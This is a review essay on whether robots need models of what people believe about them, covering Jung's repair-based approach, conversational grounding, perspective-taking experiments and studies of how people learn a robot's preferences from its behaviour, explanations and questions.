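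The learner used the I-POMDP framework to track what the teacher believed, but it did not solve its I-POMDP. It chose each comment with a separate formula, without planning how the comment would change the teacher's beliefs several turns later. This avoided the most demanding part of the computation. Callaghan and colleagues still regard the amount of computation as an obstacle to using the method for more complex tasks and richer models of people.

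The card task has the same ambiguity as the wide path. A teacher who places a fourth red card may think the learner has already ruled out the other features, or may not have worked out how to rule them out. Many participants said some sessions were easier because they had learned how to teach, not because of the learner. An understanding statement may help both kinds of teacher, even if the learner mistakes one for the other, because it gives them a possibility that the next card could eliminate.

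## Coordinating without modelling beliefs

If a learner's comment can help a teacher even when the learner has misjudged what the teacher believes, perhaps a robot doesn't need to judge what people believe either. It could watch how people respond to it and adjust its behaviour until the interaction goes smoothly. Jung argues for building robots this way, but does not reject theory of mind for the limited range of situations it fits.

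### Three assumptions about social behaviour

Jung finds three assumptions behind theory-of-mind robotics, and behind much work that never uses the term, including research on legible motion.

One assumption is that a movement gets its meaning from the hidden state that causes it, such as an intention, so an observer has to work back from the movement to the state. Jung's objection draws on conversation analysis, the study of how people organize talk from one turn to the next. On this view, people respond to what the situation calls for. Someone who says "thank you" after a kindness may or may not feel grateful, but thanks is the natural next move, and a robot could learn this without modelling gratitude.

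Participatory sense-making is the theory that people create meaning partly through the way their actions become coordinated. It challenges another tendency among roboticists, which is to assume that understanding is a matter of inference that an onlooker could do as well as a participant. *Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007) describes a study in which babies and their mothers interacted through television monitors. The babies became seriously upset when the researchers replaced the live picture of the mother with a recording from earlier in the same interaction. The mother in the recording was as expressive as before, but she was no longer responding to the baby. This suggests that people notice from infancy whether someone is responding to them, but it doesn't show that adults manage without inferring what others think.

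Jung also disputes the assumption that behaviour already contains its meaning, so that a robot with enough data could infer it. Jung argues that even a wave has only "meaning potential" until someone responds to it. In an example from De Jaegher and Di Paolo, two people talk over a video link with a slight delay. One calls a presentation pretty good, expects disagreement when the delay causes a pause, and adds "If you're into that kind of work." The other goes along with this less favourable verdict, which perhaps neither of them held at the start. The meaning changed during the exchange, as Jung would expect, but a modeller could say it changed because the speaker wrongly inferred an opinion from the pause.

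Jung proposes that robots learn policies, or rules for choosing actions, that keep an interaction going. The robot would respond promptly, notice whether the other person's behaviour depends on its own, and repair the interaction when something unexpected happens. Each action would also be a test. If the robot slows down near Ana, her next step shows whether she took this as an offer to let her go first. A robot that uses closed-loop inference would then update its estimate of what she believes before acting, but Jung's robot would choose its next action directly from her step.

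Jung's examples are less clear-cut than they seem. One is that language models produce sensible replies by predicting what plausibly comes next. But Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, found that GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, often chose actions that didn't fit what the characters in a scene believed. Jung also cites a 2016 driving planner by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues as modelling social dynamics instead of internal states. But that planner predicts a driver's reactions by assuming the driver maximizes a reward function, which is a model of what the driver wants.

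### Checking for understanding

People in conversation do much of what Jung wants robots to do. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe how a speaker presents an utterance and the listener accepts it by giving evidence that they understood it. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She checks, "Have a car?", he confirms, and she answers that they don't. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not managed to ask his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it.

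They argue that people look for positive signs of understanding, such as a nod, a relevant reply or continued attention, and don't just wait for complaints. People also demand stronger evidence when exact details matter. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time.

A robot can ground a handover in a similar way. It holds out a cup, waits for Ana's hand to close round it, and lets go only when it feels her pull. It can do this without estimating the probability that she thinks it is careful.

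However, Clark and Brennan define success as a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Their account therefore supports Jung's method better than Jung's theory. The speaker and listener may also disagree about how much understanding is enough. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who teaches a five-year-old boy a game and keeps testing him long after the boy thinks he understands. A robot teaching the boy would stop too soon if it relied on his confident nod.

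### Whose viewpoint listeners start from

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tested how far listeners rely on the knowledge they share with a speaker. Twenty people each sat opposite a research assistant whom they took for another participant, with a set of 16 slots between them. The assistant told them how to move the objects in the slots, but could not see into some of the slots. In one arrangement, the participant could see three candles and the assistant could see only the two larger ones. When the assistant asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see.

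Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the hidden slot an average of 1.01 times when it held an object that fitted the description, and 0.65 times when it held something unrelated, such as a toy monkey. They also took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object when the hidden one fitted. They reached for the fitting hidden object in 23 per cent of the trials that included one, and in most of those cases moved it. They never reached for the unrelated object. In a second experiment, 40 people put the objects in the hidden slots themselves, and still reached for the fitting one 20 per cent of the time.

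Keysar and colleagues conclude that listeners sometimes interpret speech from their own viewpoint and then use their knowledge of what is shared to correct mistakes. They suggest this is a reasonable strategy because it takes little effort and a partner can usually catch the remaining errors. It resembles a repair policy, except that the repairs depended on a first-order model. Participants usually corrected themselves before they reached for anything, and to do so they had to know what the assistant could see.

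Later experiments found that listeners use the speaker's viewpoint sooner. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*, showed 16 people a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box. Someone who hears "pick up the big..." normally has to wait for the next word to know which object is meant. But if the speaker can't see the small box, she has no reason to call the other box big, so she probably means the duck. Listeners favoured the duck before they heard the next word. Heller and colleagues also describe two earlier studies in which an instruction fitted two objects, and listeners favoured the one visible to the speaker from the earliest moments of processing the instruction. Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023), in *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, judge that the evidence now shows people using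 mutual knowledge as they process speech, not only when communication fails.

In most of these experiments, the speaker doesn't know something. People around robots often hold false beliefs, which may be harder to allow for. In *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension*, Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025) had a speaker prepare a description of a picture and look away from the screen, then changed one of the pictures while the listener watched. Listeners identified the target early only when both the old and new displays allowed it, and were slower when the displays allowed it at different moments. People may therefore be quick to allow for a partner's ignorance but struggle with a partner's outdated belief. If so, a robot can't count on people to resolve such conflicts quickly.

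### Two agents in a doorway

De Jaegher and Di Paolo describe two people who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side. Both want to end the encounter, but each step leaves them face to face again. It ends when one of them does something different, such as inviting the other to go first.

Suppose Ana and a robot reach a doorway from opposite sides, and only one can fit through at a time. If both move forward or both hold back, neither gets through. If they make the same choice 70 per cent of the time, the probability that they are still stuck after three tries is 0.7³ ≈ 0.34. A simple repair policy can solve this. After one failed try, the robot rolls back a metre, turns aside and stays still until Ana has gone through.

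Ana may have thought the robot was in a hurry, broken or about to give way. Working out which would be as hard as explaining why someone takes a wide path round a robot arm, and it wouldn't help the robot, because the same move works in all three cases. For everyday encounters like this, Jung's approach seems better than inferring beliefs.

But the robot needs a response to work with, and it may not get one at a first encounter. Ana, who is wary of robots, may see it coming and take another corridor, so the robot finds the doorway clear and has nothing to repair. De Jaegher and Di Paolo accept that people bring habits to an encounter but argue that the outcome still depends on the encounter itself, as when two French people who meet in Britain have to work out on the spot whether to kiss goodbye. Their argument doesn't apply if Ana avoids the robot.

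Repair can also come too late. If Ana steps forward because she expects the robot to stop, and it burns her with the pan of boiling water it is carrying, backing away won't undo the burn. Clark and Brennan note that some repairs are impossible even in conversation. The robot could avoid such accidents without modelling anyone's beliefs by moving slowly enough around everyone to stop in time, but then it would be slow even around people who know to keep clear.

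A preference that shows only in rare situations is even harder to handle. Suppose the robot always gives way at doors unless it is carrying emergency medicine, which happens on one crossing in 200. After 100 crossings, the probability that Ana has never seen the exception is 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. In that case, every crossing has gone smoothly, so the robot has had no misunderstanding to repair, and Ana has become more confident that it will always stop. A robot with a second-order model could predict her surprise and warn her before its first emergency delivery.

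### Whether a good policy contains a hidden model

A designer could train the robot to give such warnings without writing a model of anyone's beliefs. But the robot should warn Ana and not the nurse who sees emergency deliveries every day, because needless warnings interrupt people. To treat the two differently for the right reason, it has to track something that corresponds to what each of them expects. A modeller can therefore reply that a policy good enough to anticipate misunderstandings may contain an observer model that nobody designed.

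Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, found something similar in a simulated kitchen. They trained neural networks that had a memory to make soup with partners who differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve. The networks were rewarded for making soup, not for modelling their partners. Each network could decide whether its partner prepared ingredients or served.

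The researchers could use a linear classifier to estimate a partner's speed at each job from the trained network's memory, and the estimates improved as the network and its partner worked together. When they replaced the partner halfway through with one who had the opposite strengths, the network switched the jobs and soup production recovered. Networks that could not assign jobs stored much less information about their partners, even though they had trained with the same variety of partners. Similarly, a robot might be more likely to develop a model of what people expect if it can do something about those expectations.

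A partner's speed is not a belief, though, and Mon-Williams and colleagues leave open whether such networks can represent how others see them. The classifier also shows only that the information is in the network's memory, and the network may not use all of it.

Heller and Brown-Schmidt describe a similar theory of human conversation, in which Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod rejected the idea that speakers model each other's minds. In a later version, speakers still mark which information they share with a particular partner.

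Success at a task doesn't show whether a policy has a hidden model. Seghi, Friedrich and colleagues make this point in *A Dual-Route RSA Model of Pragmatic Inference* about Keysar and colleagues' task, in which a listener could choose correctly just by ignoring the hidden slots. In *The director task*, Rubio-Fernández (2016) found a way to tell whether a listener was doing only that. In each of 21 pairs, a director told a follower which of four pictures to click on. Both had learned that the director couldn't see the picture in the grey cell. Partway through, Rubio-Fernández secretly let the director see it. Directors then began to say things like "the orange fish" when, as far as the follower knew, the director could see only one fish.

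All 21 followers clicked on the right pictures, but 16 came to suspect that the director could sometimes see into the grey cell. Four of the other five said they had tried to ignore that cell. The suspicious followers had kept track of what the director should have known, which their clicks alone could not show.

A test for the doorway robot could likewise vary what people know while keeping their behaviour the same. Researchers would first train the robot among people who see some of its emergency deliveries and miss others. They would then have two people approach the door in the same way. Both would have been nearby for the same three deliveries, but a screen that the robot could detect would have blocked one person's view. A policy that only counts deliveries would treat the two alike, while a policy with an observer model would warn the person whose view was blocked.

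The robot might still have learned a narrow rule about screens. The researchers could test for this by having a colleague tell that person about the emergency deliveries within the robot's hearing, provided nothing like this had happened in training. If the robot then stopped warning her, it would probably be tracking what she expects, however she came to expect it. To check whether the robot acts on what it has stored, the researchers could also copy its memory from a doorway encounter with an uninformed person into one with an informed person, and see whether it gave a needless warning. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a similar transplant to find out whether a partner model still works in a new agent or task.

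If a policy failed these tests but still got people through doorways safely, that would be good evidence for Jung's view of such encounters. If it passed, it would contain a second-order model that its designers had not written, and they would have more trouble finding a wrong belief about Ana in it than in a table of probabilities.

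## Whether people can learn a robot's preferences from its behaviour

A second-order model, whether explicit or implicit in a policy, is useful only if people's beliefs about a robot are often wrong or hard to guess. If anyone who watched a robot for a while learned its preferences, the robot could plan for a single assumed observer. Legible motion takes roughly this approach to goals. Preferences are harder to convey, largely because a robot's ordinary work gives people little evidence about them.

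### What a slow cup leaves open

Goals usually come from a short list, such as the cups on a table, but Dragan points out that reward weights form a continuous space with many dimensions. When Dragan's group wanted a car to infer how human drivers weigh safety against speed, they sorted drivers into a few styles because tracking every possible set of weights was too hard. A passenger trying to infer the car's weights faces the same problem.

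Many different weights also produce the same behaviour. For the cup-carrying robot, going slowly takes 6 extra seconds, each of which loses it one point, and lowers the chance of a spill by 4 percentage points, so it goes slowly whenever the penalty for a spill is above 6 / 0.04 = 150 points. Someone who knows these figures and sees a slow carry learns only that the penalty is more than 150, whether 151 or 10,000. If the robot always takes the better option, watching it carry the same cup across the same room again reveals nothing more about the penalty.

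An empty cup is even less informative, because it can't spill, so the robot hurries whatever the penalty is. To learn more, the person has to see a situation with a different threshold. Suppose the route is longer, so that going slowly takes 12 seconds more than hurrying, but the chances of a spill are the same. The robot then goes slowly only if the penalty is above 300. If it hurries on this route but went slowly before, the penalty must be between 150 and 300.

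Driving has the same problem, even when another car is on the road. Huang and colleagues built 21,216 simulated highway situations, each with one other car. In most of them, the robot car could reach its goal without having to interact with the other car.

### Choosing what to show people

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to show people the right situations. Their car selects the examples in a training phase before the passenger's first ride. It drives exactly as it always would, unlike a legible arm, which departs from its most efficient path to make its goal clear.

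The car selects situations by modelling the person as a Bayesian observer. It picks the ones that will lead the person to assign the highest probability to its true weights. It therefore explicitly represents the person's belief about its preferences. But this observer is assumed, since nothing the person does can change the car's estimate of that belief.

The simplest version of this observer makes exact inferences, ruling out any weights under which the observed drive was not the best possible one. A single example was enough to teach such an observer, because in that situation every other set of weights under consideration would have produced a slightly different path. Real passengers can't see differences that small. Huang and colleagues therefore also modelled approximate learners, who compare the drive they saw with the drive that each set of weights would have produced. The researchers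 measured the distance between the two drives in three ways:

- By reward: how much worse the observed drive scores under those weights than the best drive would. This suits people who can't tell similar scores apart.
- By position (Euclidean distance): how far apart the two cars are on average. This suits people who can't tell similar-looking paths apart.
- By strategy: zero if both drives follow the same broad strategy, such as merging in front of the other car, and infinite if they don't.

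An approximate learner can use the distance either to keep or discard each set of weights, or to lower its probability gradually. Suppose one set of weights would have put the car an average of 1 metre from where it actually drove, and another would have put it 6 metres away. A learner with a cut-off of 2 metres keeps the first and discards the second. A gradual learner might multiply each probability by e^(−0.5 × distance), which gives a factor of 0.61 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The two rules give the same result when every distance is either zero or infinite, so there were five approximate learners in all.

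The algorithm chooses examples greedily, at each step adding the situation that most increases the probability of the true weights. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example would help. For learners who discard weights and initially consider all weights equally likely, the chosen set is provably close to the best possible, because an example rules out the same weights no matter when it is shown.

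### Did it work on people?

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched examples that the algorithm had chosen for one of six modelled learners, one exact and five approximate. In each of six new situations, the person then picked which of four drives best matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A right answer scored the confidence rating, and a wrong answer scored the negative of that rating.

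The examples chosen for a learner who uses position and a cut-off worked best, clearly better than the single example chosen for the exact learner (p = 0.025). Examples chosen for most of the other approximate learners did little better than that single example. The researchers picked the best of the five after seeing the scores, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. The number of examples had almost no correlation with the scores (r = 0.03), so showing more examples did not in itself help.

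A passenger could also learn by watching whatever the car happens to do. To test this, the researchers showed 28 more people eight situations drawn at random, making sure the set was not unusually informative or uninformative. The best set of chosen examples did better than the random set, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, came to expect it to merge in front every time. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen neither kind of merge.

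Someone who was inferring weights would not make this mistake. They would conclude from a merge in front that the gap was big enough for this car, but not what the car would do with a smaller gap. Participants seem to have learned something more like "this car cuts in". Huang and colleagues suggest that people may learn behaviour directly instead of inferring the reward behind it, or may first decide which strategy the car will use and then picture its path.

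The researchers changed the algorithm to add examples of any strategy it had not yet shown. It did this once further examples would barely increase the probability of the true weights. They tested this on 53 people, some of whom saw random examples that covered every strategy.

| Examples people saw | Compared with | p |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the best approximate learner | Chosen for the exact learner | 0.025 |
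| Chosen for the best approximate learner | Random | 0.23 |
| Random, covering every strategy | Random | 0.159 |
| Chosen for the best approximate learner, covering every strategy | Random | 0.049 |

Only the combination did significantly better than random examples, with a p-value of 0.049. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons, and a correction would probably push the p-value over the usual threshold of 0.05. Doing well on the test also doesn't establish that people understood the car's weights. Someone who had noticed roughly when the car merges in front and when behind could do well without any idea of how it trades safety against speed.

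This is a problem for a robot that assumes a Bayesian observer. Its model may predict that a few well-chosen merges in front of other cars are enough to teach a passenger the car's preferences, when the real passenger has concluded from them that the car never gives way.

### Robots that learn their preferences from a person

The car's designers had fixed its weights before anyone watched it. Many robots instead learn what to prefer from the people they work for. Such a robot acts on its current estimate of what the person wants, so that estimate serves as its preferences. The person needs to know what the estimate is to correct it.

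People change how they do a task when a robot is learning from them. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, model a person who chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a robot that takes this into account when interpreting those actions. Dragan gives the example of a map with two equally valuable places. An expert goes straight to the nearer one, so a learner doesn't find out that the other is valuable too, while a teacher visits both.

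Teaching well, however, requires keeping track of what the learner currently believes. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) notes that people may not be able to do this, and proposes that the robot report its current understanding of the reward.

A robot's questions can also show people what it understands. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, consider a robot arm that is learning to put away dishes. It shows the person two movements and asks which they prefer. It already knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. It would learn most by asking the person to choose between a low movement that ends at the stack and a high one that ends somewhere else. The robot will then learn the right height, but the person will probably conclude that it still doesn't know where the dishes go.

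To model this conclusion, Habibian and colleagues summarize what the robot has learned by the average and spread of each feature in the movements it would now choose. The modelled person expects questions to have similar averages and spreads, and the likelihood of a question falls exponentially with the squared difference. Suppose the robot would always put dishes exactly on the stack (average distance 0, spread 0) and carry them at an average height of 0.5, with a spread of 0.3. The misleading question shows one movement that ends at the stack and one that ends a distance of 1 away, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8. The heights match in average and spread, but the distances have an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. The squared difference is therefore 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the likelihood is e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61 times that of a perfect match.

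The person might at first think the robot equally likely to know where to stack or to be as unsure as the question suggests. One such question would then lower the probability that it knows from 0.5 to 0.38, and three would lower it to 0.18. If both movements in each question had ended at the stack, three questions would have raised it to 0.82.

Questions chosen only to reveal what the robot knows have the opposite fault. The robot might show two movements that both reach the stack and both rise and fall on the way, with the same average height. The person can see that height is the open issue, but their answer won't settle it. Habibian and colleagues' robot therefore picks the question with the highest value of

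expected information from the answer + λ × probability the person gives to what the robot has really learned

where λ sets how much being understood matters. The first term shrinks as the robot learns, so its questions gradually turn from gathering information to showing what it knows.

In an online survey of 50 people, participants could tell from purely revealing questions which features the robot was unsure about. Ten people then taught a real arm three tasks, once with questions chosen to be both informative and revealing, and once with questions chosen only to be informative. They rated the robot's learning about equally in both cases, but found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing. In a test with another ten people, the researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants who got the purely informative questions were unsure whether the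 robot had learned anything, even the preferences it had learned. With the combined questions, they correctly identified that it had not learned which cup to pick up.

The groups are small, but the last result tests fairly directly whether people's beliefs about a robot's preferences were right. Habibian and colleagues represent those beliefs as a probability distribution over what the robot may have learned. But the distribution depends only on the last few questions and uses the same formula for everyone. So when a participant gives an answer that makes sense only if they have misread the robot, the robot learns about the dishes from it but nothing about the misreading.

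### Showing the estimate outright

A robot with a screen can display its estimate of what a person wants. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) studied people who steer a robot arm with a joystick while the arm infers which object they want and helps them reach it. In some trials, a display showed the probability the robot assigned to each object. People steered less when they could see these probabilities, both in an online study with 25 participants and in a study with a real arm and 10 participants.

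The display also changed what their steering meant. Without it, someone who lets go of the joystick may be satisfied, tired or waiting to see what happens. With it, letting go is a kind of agreement. Suppose the display gives the fork a probability of 0.7 and the spoon 0.3, and people let go 80 per cent of the time when the leading object is the one they want and 20 per cent when it isn't. If the person lets go, the probability of the fork rises to

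(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90.

A robot that ignores the effect of its own display misses this evidence. Hoegerman and colleagues changed the robot's model of the person so that it expects them to be less willing to make an effort when the robot already favours their goal, and more willing when it doesn't. Twelve people used the robot for three kitchen tasks. With the same display, they needed fewer joystick inputs under the new model than under the old one, and felt that the robot predicted their goals better.

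The robot assumes that the person has read the display and believes it, instead of estimating what they believe about the robot. This is reasonable when the screen in front of them shows three percentages about goals. A dozen reward weights would be much harder to take in while steering an arm towards a fork.

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of preferences on a larger scale. In its online game, a person commands three robot scouts that must cross a dangerous map. Only the commander knows how much weight to give each of four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The scouts propose moves, the commander accepts or rejects each one, and the scouts revise their estimate of the four weights.

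The researchers divided 135 people equally into three groups. The first saw only the proposals. The second also got a sentence about each proposal's benefits, and the third got a fuller account that included the drawbacks and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. From time to time, participants set four sliders to show what they thought the scouts' current weights were.

People who saw only the proposals were no better at this at the end of the game than at the start (p = 0.776). Both groups that received explanations improved, and the group with full explanations was the most accurate in the second half of the game. The scouts also learned more from people who had received explanations. Yuan and colleagues measured agreement between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Agreement reached about 0.2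 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones.

Of the studies here, this is the clearest evidence that people don't learn a robot's preferences just by watching it work. The scouts' weights were hard to learn because they kept changing as the scouts learned, and the scouts made proposals to cross the map rather than to teach anyone the weights. But a robot that learns while it works will usually present the same difficulties.

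The full explanations gave people a more accurate view of the scouts' weights than the brief ones did, but the scouts did not learn significantly more from people's replies (0.4 and 0.5 were not significantly different). Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy to use the extra detail. Or the detail may have been of little use, because people could only accept or reject each of three proposals, which allows just eight possible replies.

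Yuan and colleagues' method accounts indirectly for the commander's beliefs about the scouts' preferences. The scouts assume that the commander chooses the reply that will bring the scouts' estimate closest to the truth, which requires the commander to have some idea of the current estimate. The slider settings were direct evidence of what the commander thought the estimate was, but the researchers used them only for their own analysis. The scouts did adapt their explanations to how satisfied each person said they were, but this is different from whether the person had understood.

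### Keeping two sets of preferences apart

In each of these learning systems, the robot is designed to adopt the person's preferences. That can be a mistake when the two have different jobs. Someone moving a heavy object may want to lift first and turn later, while a good helper should above all avoid pulling against them. Van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024), at Delft University of Technology and the Honda Research Institute, therefore gave the person and the robot separate reward functions in *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*.

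They also separate intentions from preferences. In their main experiment, a person and a robot arm carry a clothes hanger between three hooks. The person's intention is which hook they are heading for, and their preference is how they like to get there, for example by lowering the hanger before turning it. The preference depends on the intention, so the robot can learn that someone turns the hanger late on the way to one hook and early on the way to another.

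During each move, the robot infers the person's intention from their actions. After the move reveals which hook they chose, the robot adjusts its estimate of their reward function to fit the path they took. It then predicts how the person is likely to act next time and plans its own part accordingly.

The robot's own reward function deducts 1 point for an action that the person resists or that achieves nothing, and 0.33 points for doing nothing when the robot could have helped. Looking one step ahead, the robot should act only if its chance of being wrong is below about a third. When the hanger leaves one hook, it could be going to either of the other two. If they are equally likely, the chance of guessing wrong is a half, so the robot waits for the person to move first.

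Twenty-four people each moved the hanger nine times with this robot and nine times with one that copied whatever they had last done from the same starting hook. The copying robot did better only on the third move, which repeated the first exactly. Overall, people found the learning robot easier to work with, trusted it more, and felt that it understood their preferences and intentions better. But they did not use less force with it, partly because they found its straight-line movements unnatural. It also made wrong inferences when someone turned back halfway, because it treated the whole path as heading for the hook where the hanger ended up.

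To predict what the person will do, the robot needs to know what they expect of it, which depends on what they think it expects of them. Van der Spaa and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that the person knows the robot's latest policy. They call this an overestimate of what anyone could know, but prefer it to assuming that people expect the robot to act at random, which would give the modelled person no reason to rely on it. The method therefore represents the person's preferences in detail but does not estimate their beliefs about the robot's preferences. If a new user who expects the robot to pull the hanger out of their hands moves differently from one who trusts it completely, the method will attribute the difference to their preferences.

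### Two successors

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier work for assuming that people can see what a robot believes about their preferences. The paper's method gives the person an explicit estimate of the robot's belief, made up of 100 guesses at what that belief might be. After each robot action, the guesses that would have made the action likely gain weight and the others lose it. The person then uses the estimate to choose actions that will teach the robot what it is missing.

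The "person" in Li and colleagues' work is simulated, and the person's estimate of the robot's belief guides only the simulated person's actions. The robot can't observe this estimate, so it plans and learns using its own belief instead. It therefore still assumes that the person knows what it believes, just as van der Spaa and colleagues' robot assumes that the person knows its policy.

In simulated cooking and grid tasks, the method still brought the robot closer to the person's true preferences than three earlier methods did. The tests also showed that a person's correct second-order belief may not be enough for the robot to learn their preferences well. The researchers varied how consistently the simulated person chose the best action. The most consistent one was the quickest to form an accurate view of the robot's belief, but the robot learned that person's preferences less well than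 those of a somewhat less consistent one. Li and colleagues infer that highly rational people may be worse at choosing actions that teach the robot.

In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 participants teach a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it sets of coloured shapes and typing what they meant each set to teach. A language model matched these descriptions to the concepts the robot could learn, and the system scored how far the teacher's intention differed from what the robot had learned. For example, a teacher might intend to teach "different shapes and colors" but show three colours and only two shapes, so the robot would learn only about colours. Feedback that took the teacher's intention into account led to better teaching than either feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback.

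The concepts in the puzzle were facts about the task, not preferences, and each was either learned or not. A similar comparison for the cup-carrying robot would involve asking Ana how fast she expects it to go with a full cup, with an empty cup, and with a crowded room in the way, because her answer about the full cup alone would be consistent with almost any penalty above 150.

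## What people believe about robots, and how well models predict it

If the robot asked Ana how fast she expects it to go, it would learn her view of it and could also test its observer model by comparing her answers with the model's predictions. Many studies skip this comparison. Callaghan and colleagues, for example, measured how well people taught their card-sorting learner, but not how accurately the learner estimated those people's beliefs about it. Researchers who have questioned people or tracked their eyes have found beliefs that most observer models leave out.

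### What people think a robot can see

To predict what a robot will do next, people often have to judge what it has noticed. *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) tested this in four experiments with 155 people in total. In the first, 60 people watched a video of a humanoid robot facing two baskets, one of which held a ball. Someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the other basket. The robot then had to point to the ball. An eye tracker recorded whether people glanced at one of the robot's arms before it moved, which showed where they expected it to point.

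When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who glanced at an arm expected the robot to point to the old basket, as a person would. When it was a transparent shower curtain, four of ten expected the old basket and six the new one. The numbers are small because most people didn't glance at either arm in time, but they suggest a problem for open-loop tracking. A robot could correctly record that two people had watched the same event, and those people could still disagree about whether the robot had seen it.

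In the second experiment, the containers made distinctive sounds behind an opaque curtain. All eight people who glanced at an arm glanced at the same one. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people assumed the robot could hear where the ball went, but according to their description of the set-up, a glance at that arm meant that people assumed it could not. This contradiction makes the result hard to use.

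People can learn what a robot perceives by watching it. In the third experiment, the robot pointed correctly despite the opaque curtain or wrongly despite the transparent one. People predicted correctly only 26 per cent of the time on the first trial, 64 per cent on the second, and between 69 and 75 per cent on the last three. They adjusted quickly, but almost a third of their predictions were still wrong on the fifth trial.

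Telling people what the robot could perceive did not clearly improve their predictions overall. In the fourth experiment, 32 people read a sentence before each video saying what the robot could or couldn't perceive, and 33 read nothing. Those who read the sentences predicted correctly 63 per cent of the time and the others 44 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.106). Only the sentence about seeing through opaque structures made a significant difference on its own. With just 74 usable predictions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But people read these simple facts just before they needed them, so a robot that announces its preferences in a busy kitchen can't count on doing better.

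### Crediting a robot with beliefs about people

People may also form a view of what a robot thinks about them. In *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) showed another 155 people a video of a humanoid robot tracking a ball under one of two cups. A person twice distracted the robot deliberately and moved the ball. Nineteen per cent of the viewers predicted that the robot would still find it. The researchers infer that these viewers thought the robot had a belief about the person's intentions. Some of these viewers may instead have thought that the robot had a camera on the back of its head.

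Participants then played a game with a virtual version of the robot. Thellman and de Graaf report that people who thought the robot knew about the trick were less willing to accept unfair offers from it (*The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, a 2023 workshop paper that appears to describe the same experiment). Yet Thellman and colleagues found that when these people explicitly assessed the robot's ability to reason about minds, their answers were no different from other people's. Watching the robot find the ball influenced what people said about its reasoning but not how they played.

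A designer who checks an observer model against a questionnaire may find that it predicts people's answers well but not their actions. Ratings can also miss large differences between robots. In *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots*, Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) had 98 people solve a task with a robot that either corrected their false beliefs or went along with their mistaken instructions. People trusted the two versions about equally and attributed mental states to them to a similar degree.

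An observer model would need a third level to represent what these viewers believed about the distracted robot. There is still a good case for stopping at the second level for a robot that carries tea, but the case is weaker for one that bargains or plays games with people, if as many as a fifth of those people hold such beliefs and act on them.

### Appearance and learning

The observer models described so far don't include the robot's appearance. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. The robots, with their human-likeness scores out of 100 from a robot database, were a Toyota machine with a single gripper arm (about 10), the small humanoid Nao (46) and the very lifelike Nadine (97). Each person read about ten household chores that the robot had done and wrote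 the explanation they would expect it to give for each.

For every robot, most explanations referred to a mental capacity, and the proportion rose with the robot's human likeness. People usually mentioned perceiving, wanting or thinking, and rarely feeling or choosing. The other explanations referred to things like instructions, routines and sensors.

The researchers defined mental capacities broadly. They counted "The fridge was empty" as perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as desire, though someone could say the second of an automatic watering system. They also used only one robot at each level, so another difference between the three robots might explain part of the trend. Even so, a designer who moves an observer model from one robot to another should not assume that people will start with the same expectations.

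A robot that is still learning poses a different problem, because it often acts without a settled plan. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) first reports interviews with nine people as they watched a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake by trial and error. The participants' comments fell mostly under four themes: the character's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. One inference was that the character wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety.

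In the second study, 34 people watched clips of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One was learning to clean a room without breaking the vases, and the other was learning to push a box of medicine across a table. People judged the robots' overall progress well. They noticed that the cleaning robot improved faster at first and that the pushing robot improved faster later.

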